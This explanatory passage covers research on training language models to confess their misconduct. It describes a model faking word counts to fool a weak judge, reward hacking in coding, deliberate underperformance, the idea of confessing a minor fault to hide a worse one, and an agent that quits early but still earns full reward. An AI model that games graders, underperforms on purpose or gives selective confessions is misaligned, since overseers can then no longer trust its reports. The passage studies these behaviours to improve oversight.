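OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI counts this as a share of all cases, so the model must have failed to confess a higher share of its violations. Most of these failures occurred when the model was confused by its instructions or had not noticed its mistake.

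In another experiment, a weaker model that counted words badly judged both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge often accepted these false counts. The judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate during training, but the confessions became more accurate. Eventually the model confessed nearly every time it broke the instructions.

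Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the same judge could encourage cheating in a model's answers but honesty in its confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the check. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. In its confession, the model might again have a 50% chance of getting away with a lie, but it can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward. A judge can also verify one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults.

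Training made the model more likely to identify its misconduct as a failure to meet an objective, where before it had often said it was unsure. Results varied between tests, and confessions seemed to get worse on one in which models deliberately underperform. Barak and colleagues found that most of these confessions were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why.

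A forum reply, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, gives a reason to doubt that honesty will remain the easiest option. Once a model can predict which false statements will be accepted, it could confess to something harmless and say that nothing else is wrong. Checking that nothing else is wrong is as hard as checking the original work. For example, an agent that left out the refund notices might admit only to an untidy test file. The weak-judge experiment does not settle this objection, because an honest confession there pointed to a fault that the judge could verify.

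The judge in confession training does not need a record of the correct answer, so developers could add confessions to ordinary agent training tasks as well as specially designed ones. But confessions reveal misconduct but do not prevent it. The yen agent still earns its full reward for stopping after the first file, and training still reinforces that choice. If developers used its confession to take the reward back, the agent would again have a reason to hide unfinished work.
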